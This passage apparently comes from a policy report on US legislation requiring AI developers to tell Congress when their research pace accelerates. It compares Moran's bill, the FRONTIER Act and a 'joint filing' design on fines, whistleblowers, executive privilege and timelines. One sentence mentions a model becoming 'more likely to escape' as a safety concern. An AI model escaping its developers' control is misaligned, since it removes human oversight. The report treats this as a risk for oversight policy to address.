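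Moran's bill allows fines of up to $2 million per violation per day, so a company that stayed silent for 90 days could owe $180 million. The FRONTIER Act caps fines for reporting failures at $1 million per day. Neither bill punishes officials who fail to pass a report on to Congress. Existing notice laws also rely mainly on Congress's control of money and on officials' wish to stay on good terms with the committees that oversee them.

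**Whistleblowers.** Under a 1998 law, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to forward it to Congress. An engineer working on an NSA contract might qualify, but the concern must be about an intelligence activity, and a company's private research is not one. Officials can also hold up a complaint. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld one about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine that the inspector general had judged credible.

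The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a May 2025 bill that IFP endorses, would protect AI workers who report security weaknesses, violations of law or dangers to the public. A fast pace of research might not clearly fall into any of these categories. A notice law should therefore protect an employee who tells a committee that a company's filing is false or missing, a narrower claim that is easier to check.

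### Executive privilege

Presidents have long maintained that Congress cannot force them to reveal everything. They claim executive privilege and, as commander in chief, the authority to control national security information. In 1974 the Supreme Court recognised the privilege in a case over Nixon's tapes but held that it was not absolute. The same year an appeals court refused to enforce a Senate committee's subpoena for some of those tapes because the committee had not shown that it critically needed them.

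In 1990 President George H. W. Bush vetoed an intelligence bill partly because its definition of covert action could have required the executive branch to tell Congress when it asked foreign governments or private citizens to act for the United States. Congress dropped that wording and passed the present definition the following year. A president who objected to reporting requests to private citizens might well object to reporting conversations with private companies.

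Congress would have difficulty obtaining the NSA director's advice to the president on how to respond to a company's news, because executive privilege is strong for such advice. The privilege is weak for the company's own estimate, which is a fact about a private business and existed before any official heard it. A law that required disclosure of the estimate but not the advice would avoid most of the dispute. Placing the duty to disclose on the company would avoid still more, since a company has no executive privilege to claim.

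The president could still try to stop the company from notifying Congress. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked for help with warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, so the Justice Department sued to prevent it, citing national security. The appeals court in Washington told the two branches to negotiate instead of ruling fully for either, and then set up a procedure that let congressional staff check a sample of the documents.

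The AT&T letters were the government's own requests, so Congress should be able to get an AI company's own research figures more easily. But the November order that requires contractors to consult the White House before answering Congress lets the executive interfere more quickly than it could with a lawsuit. A statute would override the order if it stated plainly that a developer is both allowed and required to send its figures to the committees, whatever its contracts say.

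Delay may matter more than the final ruling. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 but did not hear his testimony until June 2021, after a settlement. If a dispute over an AI company's figures took that long, the figures would lose most of their usefulness before it ended.

### A company whose pace has doubled

Suppose that on 1 March a company's analysts conclude that its research is moving at twice its 2024 pace, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.8 times. Researchers direct the models that do the work. The company sees no immediate danger, and on 15 March it tells the NSA about the finding in a voluntary meeting.

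The table compares current law with Moran's bill, the FRONTIER Act and a third design, called joint filing, that combines the choices above. Under joint filing, a developer must send its estimate, range and method within seven days to the Commerce Department, the four party leaders and every member of the two intelligence committees. Cleared staff must also have access. The developer must update the figures monthly and publish the estimate and range 30 days after the first filing. If a developer briefs an agency on its pace, the agency must also notify the committees within seven days. The table assumes that each law is fully in force and uses the broader reading of Moran's bill.

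| Who learns | Present law | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act | Joint filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Everything the company chooses to say, 15 March | The same, and Commerce may share its report | The same | The same, and the agency must notify the committees by 22 March |
| Commerce Department | Nothing required | A detailed report by 8 March | A risk summary around 31 March, which may omit the pace | The full filing by 8 March |
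| Intelligence committees | No clear duty to tell them | The two chairs, by 7 April | Nothing | All members and cleared staff, by 8 March |
| Party leaders | Nothing required | All four, by 7 April | Nothing | All four, by 8 March |
| Other members of Congress | What the public knows | Four more committee chairs, by 7 April | What the public knows | The estimate and range, by 7 April |
| Public | What the company publishes | What the company publishes | A verifier's redacted findings, up to seven months later, which may omit the pace | The estimate and range, by 7 April |

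Under Moran's bill, the first legislators could hear 37 days after the company reached its conclusion. By then the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in 74 days. Joint filing would cut that to 14 days. But if the company decided that its models had not accelerated research "unprompted", it would send no report under Moran's bill, and the result would be the same as under present law.

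The FRONTIER Act column depends on how the company judges the danger. If its safety team believed that faster research made a model more likely to escape, the quarterly summary would probably mention the doubling, and the under secretary would have to read it. If the team thought its safeguards were keeping up, the summary could omit the pace and still be accurate.

Under joint filing, several dozen people would hold a commercially valuable figure for a month before investors saw it, which is long enough for someone to trade on it. Congress could remove the delay by requiring publication on the day of filing. A developer might also try to avoid reporting by never calculating its pace. The monthly reports would make that difficult, because a developer with no figure would have to tell the committees so in writing, and they could ask why.
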